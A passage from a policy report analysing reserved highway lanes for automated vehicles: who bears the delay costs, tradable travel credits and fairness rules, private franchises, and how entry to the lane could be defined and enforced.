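A toll that varies by lane and time of day spreads out departures. In Seilabi and colleagues' model, technical progress that raised the reserved lane's capacity reduced congestion almost as much as the toll did. They treat this as encouraging, but a road authority cannot choose such progress in place of a toll, because it cannot make cars follow more closely. The model keeps the capacity of ordinary lanes fixed and leaves out lane changes at the bottleneck, and both simplifications favour the reserved lane.

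### Who pays

Converting a lane may cost the authority little more than signs, markings and roadside equipment. Most of the early cost is the delay to human drivers, who can no longer use the lane. On the three-lane road described earlier, with traffic at 80% of capacity and an AV share of 10%, the queue of human drivers grows by 320 vehicles an hour and reaches 640 after a two-hour rush. If human-driven traffic then falls to 2,400 vehicles an hour, the queue takes another 24 minutes to clear, and drivers have lost 768 hours in total. At the Purdue report's value of $20 an hour, that delay costs about $15,000 a day, or $3.8 million over 250 working days, for one direction of one road.

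About 960 automated vehicles use the lane during those two hours, and each would have to pay $16 a trip to compensate the other drivers. But each saves only about 6% of its travel time, a little over a minute on a 20-minute trip, which is worth well under a dollar. No toll or fairness rule can fix this, because the drivers who gain from the lane gain far less than the others lose. Compensation becomes possible only when the lane reduces total delay.

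This burden would probably fall on people with less money. According to the Purdue report, mainly higher-income people are likely to own automated vehicles in the early years. Buses could ease this burden if they shared the lane, as supporters of the Michigan project hoped.

For the whole transition from human-driven to automated vehicles, Seilabi and colleagues propose tradable travel credits. The authority gives every traveller credits and charges credits for using each road and lane. Travellers who need more buy them from those with some left over. The authority may give human drivers and owners of automated vehicles different amounts, but nobody may end up worse off than without the lanes and credits. In the first of ten periods, human drivers must also benefit at least 86% as much as owners of automated vehicles. This minimum falls to zero by the seventh period, to encourage people to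 switch.

They tested the scheme on an invented network of eight junctions, starting at an AV share of 10%. The table shows the first period, with travel times in minutes and the average benefit per traveller in the model's cost units:

| Policy | Human drivers: time | Benefit | Automated vehicles: time | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reserved lanes | 26.3 | – | 26.3 | – |
| Reserved lanes only | 27.1 | −18 | 22.0 | +88 |
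| Lanes and credits | 26.7 | +6 | 22.0 | +158 |
| Lanes, credits and fairness rule | 26.8 | +19 | 23.3 | +8 |

Over all ten periods, total travel time with credits was only 0.7% longer with the fairness rule than without it, and still shorter than with reserved lanes alone. In the first five periods, human drivers with the lowest value of time, a proxy for low income, gained the most compared with having only the lanes.

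However, the first-period gains seem overstated. With the fairness rule, human drivers spend about half a minute longer on the road, and since they are 90% of travellers, the average trip becomes slightly longer. Credits only move money between travellers, so both groups could gain only if the faster routes went to people who value their time most, and the published averages do not show this. The result for the fairness rule may still hold in later periods, when reserved lanes save more time in the model.

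Public acceptance may be a bigger obstacle than the mathematics. According to the Purdue report, the British government dropped a national plan for road charges in 2007 after 1.8 million people signed a petition against it. Credits might be easier to accept because the authority hands them out free, but people would still have to pay to drive more than their allowance.

A government can also pass the cost to a private company. Su and Wang (2021) study private franchises for automated roadways where the number of automated vehicles depends on what the roads offer. A franchise protects taxpayers only if the company bears the risk that people buy automated vehicles later than expected. If the contract guarantees the company's income or lets it close the lane to human drivers early, the public bears that risk instead. Michigan's planned 50-year concession raises the same concern.

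### Which vehicles may enter?

SAE's automation levels are a poor basis for deciding which vehicles may enter the lane, because they do not determine headway. If the lane is meant to increase throughput, the rule should require a working data link and a maximum headway. If it is meant to improve safety, each driving system's safety record is more relevant than its level.

An authority can check entry in several ways, but each has a weakness. Cameras can read a number plate and look up the model, much as Michigan's law would allow, but this doesn't show whether the driver has switched the system on. The car could transmit that information, but the authority would have to trust the manufacturer and protect the signal against tampering. Roadside radar can measure headways without any data from the car, but a car with a long headway may be legitimately leading a platoon.

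Even a few people driving by hand reduce the lane's capacity, whether they entered it illegally or own automated vehicles and have switched the system off. A reserved lane carries 4,000 vehicles per hour if everyone uses automation. If the vehicles are in random order, the formula for mixed traffic gives about 3,360 when one vehicle in ten has a human driver and about 2,940 when one in five does.

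If a car keeps transmitting its speed and braking while a person drives it, the vehicle behind can still follow at 0.9 seconds, and a lane where people drive one car in ten carries about 3,640 vehicles an hour. Liu and colleagues simulated the same idea with radio devices in ordinary cars. The rule should therefore require the data link to stay on when the driver takes over.

Drivers of Level 2 and Level 3 cars will sometimes have to take over. At 100 km/h, the car's distance from the front of the vehicle ahead then has to increase from 25 metres to 50, and the vehicles behind it have to slow down too. Making the driver leave the lane at once would add a lane change to an already difficult moment, and with a barrier it would be impossible until the next opening. A workable rule would let the driver keep driving manually to the next exit from the lane and penalise only repeated or long stretches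 of manual driving. Enforcing it would require a record of when each driver took over, which raises privacy questions.

The US Department of Transportation is updating its regulations and working on a framework for automated and human-driven vehicles to share the highways, according to *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026). That aim seems to favour mixed traffic over separation, but it does not by itself prevent a state from reserving a lane. If the framework included a standard signal that a vehicle is driving itself, states could use the signal to enforce the rules of reserved lanes, and other vehicles could use it on roads without them.
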